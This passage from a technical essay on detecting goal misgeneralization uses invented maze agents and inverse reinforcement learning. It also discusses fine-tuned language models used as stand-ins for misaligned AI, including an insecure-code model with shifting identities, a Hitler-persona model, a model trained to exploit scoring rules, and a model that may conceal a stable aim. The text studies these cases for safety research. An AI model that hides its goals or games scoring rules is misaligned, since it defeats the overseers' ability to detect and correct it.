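The second cause is indifference. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When later researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Its earlier choices had varied because it had no preference between the countries.

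The test has 175 short questions, each with either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Others ask what tools the model has, or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend. Models answer in their own words, so a model that finds a question unclear can say so every time without contradicting itself. Graham and colleagues sample each model 20 times per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorts the 20 answers into groups that are incompatible with each other. The score, H, is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, the same measure of randomness that MEG applies to actions.

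The score H is 0 when all 20 answers are compatible, 0.20 when one of the 20 takes a different position, and 0.69 when the answers split evenly between two positions. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. They held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues then tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been further trained on narrow material, such as code with unmentioned security flaws. These averaged 0.10 to 0.85 higher. The insecure-code version averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same account every time.

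These results matter for testing a search because researchers use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for AI with bad goals. They usually report how often such a model gives a misaligned answer, but a rate of 30% could come from a model with a stable aim that it sometimes conceals or from one that switches between characters. Another tested model had learned from harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. This looks more like a topic that comes up whatever the question than a stable persona, and a search that found these answers would not have found competent pursuit of a goal.

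A loss of ability may explain some of the contradictions. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%, and that of a model trained to exploit scoring rules fell to 74%. But the Hitler model's score did not drop, and it still contradicted itself. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

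They checked the sorting with sets of answers whose correct grouping they knew, and Opus 4.8 grouped all 87 correctly. The choice of questions is a harder problem, because developers train their models to give particular answers on topics like drink-driving. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the frontier models. A model that gives the same terrible advice 20 times can also score 0. The test can therefore show that a failure has no single position behind it, but not that a consistent failure comes from a goal.

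### One ranking for many levels

Repeating one level can't separate B from E, because each finishes in the same place every time. Changing the starting square helps, as it does with MEG. If the walls change too, B has to make different moves to reach the corner, so a fixed habit is unlikely to get it there.

Brown and Young varied the maze in this way, so the object scores they fitted to each agent's choices had to hold across many levels. The choice probabilities also have to be consistent with one another for the scores to describe an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring by odds of 4 to 1, and the blue ring to a green plus by 3 to 1. The scores then imply odds of 12 to 1 for the red cross over the green plus, or a probability of about 92%. No set of scores could match an agent with circular preferences.

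The scores predicted 89.73% of held-out pairs correctly, which indicates that most of the preferences were consistent with one another. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had learned to fetch particular objects and the test included a colour and two shapes that none of them had seen.

The 89.73% figure excludes pairs in which the agent's two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, because they showed hardly any preference to predict. With 100 runs each, an agent with no preferences would exceed that threshold by chance in more than a third of pairs, but predictions for those pairs would be right only about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence of stable preferences.

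A preference for one object over another isn't evidence of competence by itself, because the comparison ignores runs in which the agent reached neither. An agent that reached object A 8 times and object B twice, and timed out in the other 90 runs, would count as preferring A by 80% to 20%. Brown and Young recorded timeouts separately and included "no goal" as an extra competitor when fitting the scores. If an agent reaches A in 60 runs, B in 10 and neither in 30, the fit uses three comparisons: A beats B 86% of the time, A beats "no goal" 67% of the time, and B beats "no goal" 25% of the time. They set the score for "no goal" to zero, so a positive score for an object means the fit predicts that the agent, with only that object present, is more likely to reach it than to time out.

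Stable preferences can also reflect what an agent is able to see. Black objects had the least influence on what the agents pursued, and black is the colour of the maze walls. An agent may pass a black ring because it values other things more, or because it doesn't distinguish the ring from a wall. The second explanation would make it resemble mouse D, which can't recognise cheese outside the corner, and a consistent ranking fits both. (Brown and Young went on to predict such rankings from the agents' training histories.)

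### Scoring a family of levels

A search can apply this by scoring a family of related levels instead of one level. It could propose a maze, generate three variations with different starting squares, cheese positions and walls, and run the mouse 25 times in each of the four mazes. This takes the same 100 runs as before.

Graham and colleagues give a formula that suits the purpose, although they use it for differently worded versions of a question. Let G be where the mouse finishes and V the level. The total spread of finishing places splits into two parts:

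$$H(G) = H(G \mid V) + I(G;V)$$

The first part is the average spread among runs in the same level. The second is the extra spread that appears when all the levels are put together. For a family of K levels, one possible fitness function is

$$S = \bar{G}^{R} \times \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{H(G)}{\ln K}\right)$$

where $\bar{G}^{R}$ is the average regret. This is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. The table uses idealized mice and four levels. The cheese and the starting square are in a different place each time, and the lost mouse finishes in any of 20 squares with equal probability.

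| Agent (invented) | Regret | Spread within levels | Extra spread across levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeks the cheese | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| B, seeks the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, lost | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| E, stuck beside its start | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

E no longer looks like B, because E's finishing place changes with its starting square. B can also vary its route without penalty, since only the finishing place counts.

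A broken agent can finish in the same place from many starting points. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck near the top of the map might have got stuck there from almost anywhere. A search that designs every level in the family could produce the same result by building funnels that lead any moving mouse to one square. Fixing the rule for generating variations before the search begins would limit this, as would running a random mover in the same family and discounting the places it also reaches. The searcher should then confirm a high score on new variations, much as Brown and Young tested their rankings on pairs they had held back.

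The result also depends on how the searcher describes where the agent finishes. Recording the final square works for a mouse that seeks a corner, but a mouse that seeks a dish will finish in a different square whenever the dish moves, and it will score zero unless the searcher records which object it reached. Even that isn't enough to detect the sphere-visiting agent's habit of following its partner, which requires recording how close the two stay.

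## Whether the search must know the goal in advance

Most of the scores that separate mouse B from mouse C depend on something the investigator chose beforehand, such as a named corner, a list of possible goals, or a way of recording where the mouse finishes. One objection to automated search is therefore that it will find only wrong goals that somebody has already guessed, if someone must specify an agent's goal before the search can detect skilful pursuit of it.

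### The circularity argument

Written out as premises, the objection is:

1. Competence is success by some standard.
2. For an agent that doesn't pursue the intended goal, the right standard is the goal it does pursue.
3. That goal is what the search is supposed to reveal.
4. So the search cannot reward competence until it has already succeeded.

The conclusion is too strong, because a search can try many standards without knowing which one will fit. Someone with fifty keys can find out whether any of them opens a door by trying them all. Similarly, a search can credit a level if the mouse does well by at least one goal g in a class $\mathcal{G}$:

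$$S(\theta) = G^{R}(\pi;\theta) \times \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\, \max\bigl(0,\; q_g(\theta) - b_g(\theta)\bigr)$$

This score is the earlier product of regret and success above a baseline, except that the computer picks the goal. To rescue the argument and make it harder to dismiss, a critic would have to show that any class of goals wide enough to include the agent's real goal also includes a goal to fit each breakdown, so that no class works.

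The search probably doesn't have to reveal the goal either. A search scored on regret can find distinguishing levels and leave people to work out the goal, but regret alone would also select levels where the agent merely breaks down.

### A goal for every breakdown

Suppose that in one of its 89 fruitless runs, mouse C stops halfway along a passage and stays there until time runs out. From then on, its behavior perfectly fits the goal "stay in this square". If the class of goals includes that one for every square, C looks as competent as B, and its regret is just as high. The stuck mouse E fits such a goal perfectly in every run.

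This trivial-goal problem is very general. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and that a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite an older result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot settle which goals are meaningful, so an outside principle is needed. A common choice is to ask whether the goal is useful for prediction.

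MacDermott and colleagues guard against such goals by excluding the agent's own actions from the target variables. This rules out "press left, then left again" but not "stay in this square", because the second goal is about the mouse's position.

A large class also makes lucky matches more likely. Suppose a lost mouse is equally likely to finish in any of 20 squares and gets four runs in each level. In about 27% of levels, it will finish in the same square at least twice, and so will seem to achieve some goal in at least half its runs. In about 1 level in 100, it will do so at least three times, so a search through 10,000 levels would find about 96 such levels. The search can correct for this by choosing the goal from one set of runs and scoring it on fresh ones, where the lost mouse's success rate falls back to 5%. But fresh runs don't expose E, because it pushes against the same wall again.

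### Restricting the class without naming the goal

One way to exclude E's goal is to check it against the agent's behavior in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one available in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level, and nobody has to name either in advance. For a mouse that learned to fetch cheese, the set excludes "stay where you start", because the mouse left its starting square in training.

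The definition still allows patchwork goals, which change from one maze to another. "Get the cheese in the training mazes, and stay in this square in the new one" fits everything the mouse did in training, because training didn't include the new maze. Excluding such goals requires a further rule that a goal must use terms that apply in every level, such as "the top left corner" or "the nearest dish". The definition is also too strict for a clumsy agent, because one bad move in training could exclude the goal it pursues. A usable version would have to tolerate some mistakes.

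Shah and colleagues use a related idea, calling a goal consistent with a setting if the model shows the corresponding ability there without further tuning. In their examples, the misgeneralized goal is consistent with both training and the test, while the intended goal is consistent only with training. One of their agents is meant to chop trees sustainably but chops them as fast as possible, and they describe the underlying capability as chopping trees at a given speed. Each speed is then a possible goal, and a program could score all of them without anyone having guessed "as fast as possible".

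But someone has to think of including speed among the candidate goals. If the candidates had all been places, the search would have missed the tree-chopping agent and the sphere-visiting agent that followed its partner.

Restricting the class of goals thus reduces false discoveries but makes the search miss more real ones. This is worthwhile if a small vocabulary of places, objects, companions and speeds covers most of what agents learn to pursue, but nobody has measured how much it covers.

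### Preferring simple goals

A search could give contrived goals less credit, instead of excluding them, by favoring goals with short descriptions. A goal that lists every move in a maze takes longer to describe than "Go to the corner." But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity cannot separate real goals from contrived ones. They were writing about an AI that tries to infer what people want from what they do, but their mathematics applies to any agent that may make mistakes.

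"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes behaviour using two parts. A reward function R represents what the agent wants, and a planner p turns R into a policy, including any biases and mistakes the agent has. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes the pair compatible with π, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always output π.

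For a version of mouse B that makes no random moves, compatible pairs include the following.

| Planner | What the mouse wants |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortest route to its goal | To be in the corner |
| Ignores its goal and makes exactly B's moves | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To make B's moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to make B's moves |
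| Does the opposite of what its goal requires | To stay out of the corner |

All five predict the same moves in every maze, so testing the mouse in more levels cannot tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

They then ask whether the sensible pair is the simplest. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. For any compatible pair (p, R), they show that

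$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p,R) + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bigl|K(-p,-R) - K(p,R)\bigr| \leq c$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores its goal, 0 is the reward function that values nothing, −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, and c is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The first result holds because a program can take the sensible pair, run the planner on the goal to get the policy, and relabel that policy as a planner paired with the reward function 0, all with only a few extra lines. The second holds because adding two minus signs also makes a program only slightly longer.

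Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. It would penalize the pair in which the mouse wants to make B's moves if the planner had to work out B's move again for each action it considered. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can detect this kind of goal, work out B's move once and make it.

### How far the theorem reaches

These results show only that the sensible pair is nearly tied with absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it loses to them, and argue for this informally. Human biases are intricate (an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), people disagree about what counts as rational, and thousands of years of effort have not produced a simple theory. These reasons don't carry over easily to a mouse trained in small mazes. If the shortest program for B's behaviour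 works by planning a route to the corner, the absurd pairs have to contain that program plus some wrapper code, which makes them slightly longer. But that is a small margin to rely on, and it could disappear in a different programming language.

A better answer is that a search doesn't need to separate pairs that predict the same behaviour. An AI meant to help people has to distinguish someone who loves the corner from someone who hates it but keeps ending up there, because they need opposite kinds of help. A search for troublesome levels would return the same levels for both. The search does have to separate B from C, but those two behave differently. The theorem is therefore much less damaging to a search than to the project Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

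The ambiguity still matters for repairs. Mouse D wants the cheese but cannot recognise it outside the corner. If D goes to the corner whenever it sees no cheese, it may behave exactly like B on every level a search can build. Developers would want to train D to recognise cheese and B to want it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add a few "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. The measures in earlier sections already include some of these. The device mixture of Orseau and colleagues treats "ignores its goal and makes exactly B's moves" as a mechanical rule, so that explanation counts against goal-seeking. Leaving actions out of the target variables rules out making B's moves as a goal, and assuming that agents do better than chance at what they want rules out the reversed pairs. None of these assumptions refers to the corner,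 and each is easy to defend for a mouse in a maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that blocking the standard absurd pairs still leaves hybrids, which use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest. Assumptions about mistakes can also be wrong. Many methods assume that an agent's mistakes are random deviations from the best action. If a mouse habitually turns left at junctions because its navigation is flawed, someone using such a method will conclude that the mouse likes whatever lies on the left.

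They also consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Examining the procedure she follows would distinguish the two, provided that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" is labelled correctly. Quantities in neural networks have no labels, so researchers have to infer what they mean. Arghal and colleagues could locate the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity to within two squares on average, even on 15 × 15 grids. The prompt had told the model what its goal was, so this is evidence of where the model represented the goal, not of which goal it was pursuing. That evidence would still be useful for D. If researchers found no trace of the moved cheese in its network, poor recognition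 would be the more likely explanation.

### Competence at what every goal requires

Competence must still be judged by some standard, but that standard can be a skill that many goals require rather than the goal the agent pursues. Control levels separated B from C by testing navigation, without anyone naming B's goal.

The test works only when the agent's skill isn't in doubt. Arghal and colleagues let their language model see the whole grid because language-model agents, including frontier models at the time, performed poorly when they could see only part of it. For instance, they backtracked needlessly. The researchers found it hard to tell whether agents with a partial view lacked skill or direction. A search with control levels would discard most such cases, including any in which an unskilled agent was also pursuing the wrong goal.

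Passing a skill test shows only that an agent could have done what its designers wanted but didn't. That is true of both B and D, and it might also be true of an agent that makes little effort. Skill tests therefore let a search reward competence without the goal being specified in advance, but they don't show that the agent used its competence to pursue any goal.

### Whether there is a fact to find

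Rajcic and Søgaard object, more basically, that there may be no objective fact about what the mouse is pursuing. Even if it always gets the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or only one ingredient of the cheese. It might or might not accept cream cheese instead. As with their tennis match, they see no general way to say which level of detail is correct.

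They don't expect looking inside the agent to settle this either, and write that "If we probe for intentional behavior, we will of course find instances of it." Different networks can produce the same behaviour in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow is heading for cheese even if nothing inside it represents cheese. They also cite research suggesting that the brains of real mice track progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself.

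This is a good reason not to treat a high score as the discovery of a desire, but a search can use testable predictions without making that claim. We can test whether B will go to the corner in the next 50 mazes without deciding whether mice want things. For the stuck mouse E, the prediction that it will return to the square where it got stuck last time fails as soon as the starting square moves. Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this and say they are open to treating such measures as useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

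The problem of detail also becomes easier to manage. If "the corner" and "the corner within 50 steps" predict the same behaviour in every level the search can build, the search need not choose between them. If they predict different behaviour in some level, running the agent there will provide evidence. The result still depends on the choice of levels and vocabulary, so two teams that choose differently could reasonably report different goals for the same mouse.

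### Agents with more than one goal

The circularity argument and most replies to it refer to "the goal" an agent pursues, though an agent may pursue more than one. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where they could explicitly specify only some goals to the agent. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, and they call this implicit goal conditioning.

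An invented mouse F shows what this does to the scores. F goes straight to the corner in some mazes and straight to a dish in others, and never fetches the cheese. In any single maze it looks as purposeful as B. But the consistency score from the previous section, applied to a family of four mazes in which F chooses the corner twice and the dish twice, gives

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 4} = 0.5$$

where B gets 1. (This assumes that the search records dishes as a single destination.) If F had four destinations and chose a different one in each maze, it would score 0, the same as the stuck mouse. A search that assumes a single goal would discard an agent that is competent in every level it visits.

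Adding conditional goals to the class, such as "the corner if there is a wall beside the start, otherwise the dish", brings back the trivial-goal problem. Suppose F chooses at random, and the search considers 20 yes-or-no features of the layout, each independent and equally likely to be present or absent. A given feature has a 1 in 8 chance of predicting F's choices in all four mazes, whether its presence goes with the corner or with the dish. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 93%. With 12 mazes, it falls to about 1%. The search can therefore include conditional goals, but it needs many more levels per agent.

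Mixtures can also be orderly. Brown and Young trained most of their agents to fetch one object and then a second. The agents continued to value features of the first object after the second stage, even features that the second object lacked. Brown and Young then built a model that predicts such preferences from the training history. It represents an agent by a few hidden values and simulates how training would change them. For an agent trained on one object, the simulation adjusts the values to increase

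$$J = P + \tau\, h(P)$$

where P is the probability that the agent reaches the object before time runs out, h(P) is the entropy of that outcome, and τ sets how imperfectly the agent learns. With τ = 0.25, for example, J is highest when P is about 98%. The model fits the agents' choices well. This suggests that training history could tell a search which goals to take seriously, and that would be a better guide than simplicity.

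These results don't contradict Dorn and colleagues. Brown and Young's scores summarize how often an agent chose each object but don't show what decided each choice. An agent that always went for the red cross when a wall stood on its left, and for the blue ring otherwise, would appear in their data to have a roughly even preference.

### What is left of the circle

A search can reward competence before anyone knows the goal, but it cannot recognise pursuit of a goal outside the class of goals it can describe. Suppose it first collects levels in which the mouse passes the control and still has high regret, and then tests every goal in its class on fresh levels. The search can explain B's failures by itself if the class includes corners, but if the class includes only objects, B's levels remain unexplained, like D's.

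That pile is much more useful than the output of a search scored on failure, because the controls have already removed most of the breakdowns. An investigator looking through it may notice that many runs end in the same corner, add corners to the vocabulary and run the search again.

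## Finding candidate goals by experiment

An investigator who notices that many unexplained runs end in the same corner has inferred a goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this inference by looking for reward functions that the behaviour would maximize. An automated search could use this method to propose candidate goals as the search runs.

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly studies human experts whose aims a machine should learn. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) says that most earlier methods used data from one fixed environment and tried only to reproduce the expert's behaviour there. A search for wrong goals can gather more varied data, because it can test the same agent in any number of environments.

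### Two kinds of ambiguity

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that a well-chosen environment can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can.

Amin and Singh call the permanent kind of ambiguity representational. Adding the same amount to the reward for every square, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, changes no decision in any maze. They consider this superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. A constant reward is a harder problem because it fits any behaviour, so they require a method to succeed only when the agent's true reward is not constant. This assumes that the mouse has some goal.

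Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or the agent also gets a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that y is no longer on the way shows whether the agent values y. A further maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this kind of ambiguity.

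An experimenter with unlimited control over the environment could remove experimental ambiguity very quickly. The experimenter first finds the best and worst squares by offering the agent choices between pairs. Each remaining square is then offered against a gamble between the best and the worst, with the odds adjusted until the agent is nearly indifferent. One environment can test many squares at once. With 100 squares and a precision of 1%, it takes about 7 environments to find the best square, 7 more to find the worst, and another 7 to determine all the other values. But an experimenter who can only move walls cannot turn a step into a gamble between distant squares.

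For that more realistic case, Amin and Singh track every reward function that fits the behaviour so far. They choose the next maze to rule out as many of these as possible, even if the agent gives the least informative response. They tested this on 10 × 10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes it was 0.97 at best, a level the selected mazes reached after 16 rounds. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5. Random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while, so a search cannot rely on adding more of them to separate candidate goals.

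### Choosing levels that separate rival goals

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the level where uncertainty about the reward would cost the most. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the current belief, which gives each possible reward function a probability. The next level is the θ that achieves

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

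The bracketed term is the regret of a policy π if the true reward is R. Because the same π is evaluated against every possible reward, the result is large only where those rewards require different behaviour. Suppose the cheese and the corner are equally likely to be the goal, and a run ends when the mouse reaches either one. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy achieves both goals and the value is 0. If they are in opposite directions, any policy has an expected regret of about 0.5. The formula therefore selects distinguishing levels and, unlike the regret that earlier scores used, doesn't depend on how well the mouse performs.

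In one maze experiment, an expert earned a reward of 1 for reaching any of three goal squares and lost 1 for stepping on lava. The program could add or move obstacles and saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either, partly because some were impossible to solve.

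Results on harder tasks were mixed. The researchers trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in environments where they had never observed the expert. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's, policies in a maze with continuous movement scored 71 when the rewards were inferred from selected environments, 53 when the environments were chosen randomly, and 52 when there was only one. Selection also helped with a simulated swimming robot, but random choice did slightly better with two others.

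Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose levels by how informative they are about the expert's reward. Their expert acts somewhat randomly but favours better actions, much like the agent in MEG's model. A level is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. For a single choice between two squares, where the expert picks one with probability p, the information about the difference in their rewards is proportional to p(1 − p). A choice with even odds is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that goes the same way 99% of the time. To learn how much more a mouse values the corner than a dish, a search should put the dish close and the corner far enough away that the mouse is about equally likely to go to either.

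Rewards have many parts, so the full criterion uses matrices. If $H_\theta$ is the information that level θ offers and $H_k$ is the total from the k levels so far, the gain from θ is

$$g_k(\theta)=\max_{v}\frac{v^{\top}H_\theta\, v}{v^{\top}H_k\, v}$$

where v is a possible error in the estimated reward. The gain is highest when a level reveals a lot about something that earlier levels left uncertain. The estimates are unreliable at first, so the full method begins with a warm-up that goes through the available levels in turn. (The experiments used a closely related formula.)

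Villin and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. On randomly generated environments, the advantage depended on how unevenly the environments differed from one another, and cycling did almost as well when they all differed to a similar degree.

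The method often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. When such a maze was open, the expert moved at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information. The newer result matters in a search for wrong goals because a search scored on regret discards levels where the cheese is walled off, even though B would still walk to the corner there and a cheese-seeker would have no particular reason to. The search should include these levels again when the task changes from finding failures to explaining them.

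Selecting levels well cannot make up for a narrow supply of them. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error in a new environment, and that the rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If a level generator always puts a dish in the corner, for example, no selection rule can distinguish an agent that seeks the dish from one that seeks the corner.

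### A demonstrator assumed to be competent

These methods assume that the demonstrator is good at getting what it wants. Amin and Singh assume optimal behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that better actions are more likely, with a level of skill that the program can either assume or estimate. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert does as well as possible for a known amount of randomness, and show that if the expert falls short of this, the results gain an error proportional to the shortfall. These assumptions are reasonable for a skilled human, but a search that has to tell B from C needs to determine whether the system is competent, not assume it.

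A program that assumes competence will conclude that the stuck mouse E values the square beside the wall. Varying the starting square helps. If E started from every square in turn and always stayed put, only a constant reward would make all its behaviour optimal. So if only constant rewards fit a mouse's behaviour, that could be a warning that the mouse isn't pursuing any place. But under Amin and Singh's strict assumption, one careless step by B could also rule out the corner.

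Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine how much of it comes from the goal and how much from the planner, so better algorithms won't remove the need for some such assumption. A search can still use inverse reinforcement learning to suggest goals, provided it first checks general skills with control levels and then tests each suggestion.

### Predicting preferences from training history

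Training history can suggest candidate goals before the agent enters any test level. Brown and Young's simulation of training from the previous section, which they call latent policy gradients, does this. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten hidden numbers, which determine a value v for each object based on its colour and shape. An agent alone with an object of value v reaches it in time with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

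If the simulated training continues until the objective J stops improving, and the maze contains only the goal object g, the value of any object o becomes

$$v_{\text{new}}(o)=v(o)+\frac{s(o,g)}{s(g,g)}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v(g)\right)$$

where s(o, g) measures how similar the two objects are to the agent. Training raises the value of the goal to 1/τ and carries similar objects along with it. Brown and Young estimated the similarities and τ from the behaviour of all their agents together, using 57 shared numbers.

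Their estimates can be used to predict what an agent trained only on red crosses would do with a blue cross and a red ring. The value of the red cross rises from −1.38 to 1.43, so the simulated agent reaches it about 81% of the time. The blue cross ends at 0.57 and the red ring at −1.34. In a maze with both, the model predicts the agent will reach the blue cross first in about 58% of runs, the red ring in 9%, and neither in 33%. Shape matters more than colour here because crosses had the strongest influence of any feature.

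To fit and test the method, Brown and Young added 190 agents, trained with a distractor object that gave no reward, to their original 108. Across all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of clear-cut cases, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored runs that reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting. On held-out agents, the method's average prediction error, measured as a divergence between predicted and actual outcomes, was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. When fitted only to agents trained on one object, the method had an error of 0.185 on agents trained on two in sequence, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

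Watching the agent is still more informative than knowing its history. Scores fitted to each agent's own choices predicted about 90% of held-out pairs, while the closest comparable figure for latent policy gradients is 79%. The setting was also very simple. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm in 8 × 8 mazes, with one or two stages of training and one agent per training history. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. It has no term for places, so it could not have identified the corner as a candidate goal for mouse B.

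### A loop that proposes goals and tests them

A search could combine these ideas in a loop. The version below is an illustration.

1. Run a quality-diversity search with the mouse's final position as a descriptor, so that the search tries to vary where the mouse ends up. Use only levels where the mouse passes a matched control, and record the ending of every run.
2. Describe each ending in several ways, such as by its square, the nearest object or its distance from the start. Group the runs that share a description.
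3. Turn each large group into a candidate goal.
4. Build new levels in which the candidate and rival explanations predict different endings, and record the predictions before running the mouse.
5. Keep the candidate only if it predicts the new endings better than the best mechanical rule found in the earlier levels.

Suppose the search records 1,000 runs by mouse B. Despite the pressure for variety, B ends in the top left corner in 940 of them, at the cheese in 50, and elsewhere in 10. The archive keeps only one level per final square, so it would contain one entry for the corner and up to 60 for other squares. The record of all runs is therefore important, because someone who looked only at the archive might think that B wanders.

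The top left corner becomes a candidate goal, but other explanations fit many of the same runs. Most of the starting squares were near the bottom right, so B may be heading for the square furthest from its start. Or it may be following a rule, such as "go up if possible, otherwise left". To tell these explanations apart, the search generates 50 new mazes with the start near the top, the furthest square at the bottom, and a pocket of walls that would trap a mouse following the rule.

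| Explanation (invented numbers) | Correct in the 1,000 recorded runs | Correct in the 50 new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the top left corner | 94% | 47 |
| Goes to the square furthest from the start | 85% | 1 |
| Goes up if possible, otherwise left | 60% | 0 |

The search keeps the corner as a candidate goal because 47 of 50 predictions were correct, which means the true rate in mazes of this kind is probably above 83%. For E, the search drops the goal "stay near the start" because the rule "keep pushing left" predicts the group of endings beside the start just as well.

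A later round could refine the candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around one corner of the maze, and the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large. B's goal might also be a region rather than a single square. Walling off the corner square would show whether B stops beside it or goes elsewhere.

Step 5 is strict enough that the loop could reject the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, the CoinRun agent. The permeable-wall test on that agent was a round of this loop done by hand, but it compared only two goals, and a short mechanical rule might also predict the agent's behaviour. The search should therefore keep skilful failures that a simple rule explains in a separate group for a person to review.

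### Why the test needs new levels

Levels used to infer a goal cannot also confirm it, because the search selected them by how the mouse behaved there. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner half the time and to the cheese half the time, whatever the maze. If a search runs it once per level and keeps only the levels where it misses the cheese, every run in the kept set will have ended in the corner. The corner goal fits that set perfectly, but it will correctly predict only half of the runs in new levels.

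Trying many descriptions adds to the problem, because some will match how a lost mouse's runs end just by chance, as happens with a large class of goals. Testing on new levels exposes these chance matches too.

If a candidate goal fails and someone revises it to fit the test results, the revised goal needs testing on a new set of levels, because the old levels helped to suggest it.

### What behaviour can reveal about new environments

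A search can test predictions only in levels it can build, but the agent may later face situations that no simulator includes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much past behaviour can reveal about an agent's choices in such cases. They assume that the agent uses an internal model of causes and effects to choose what it expects to be best, and that this model correctly predicts the results of its decisions in training. They then ask whether an observer can rule out any decision in a new environment.

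The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient that level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 may not be the best choice there, because the other 60% of patients had different blood pressure in training. They may differ from the first group in hidden ways, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

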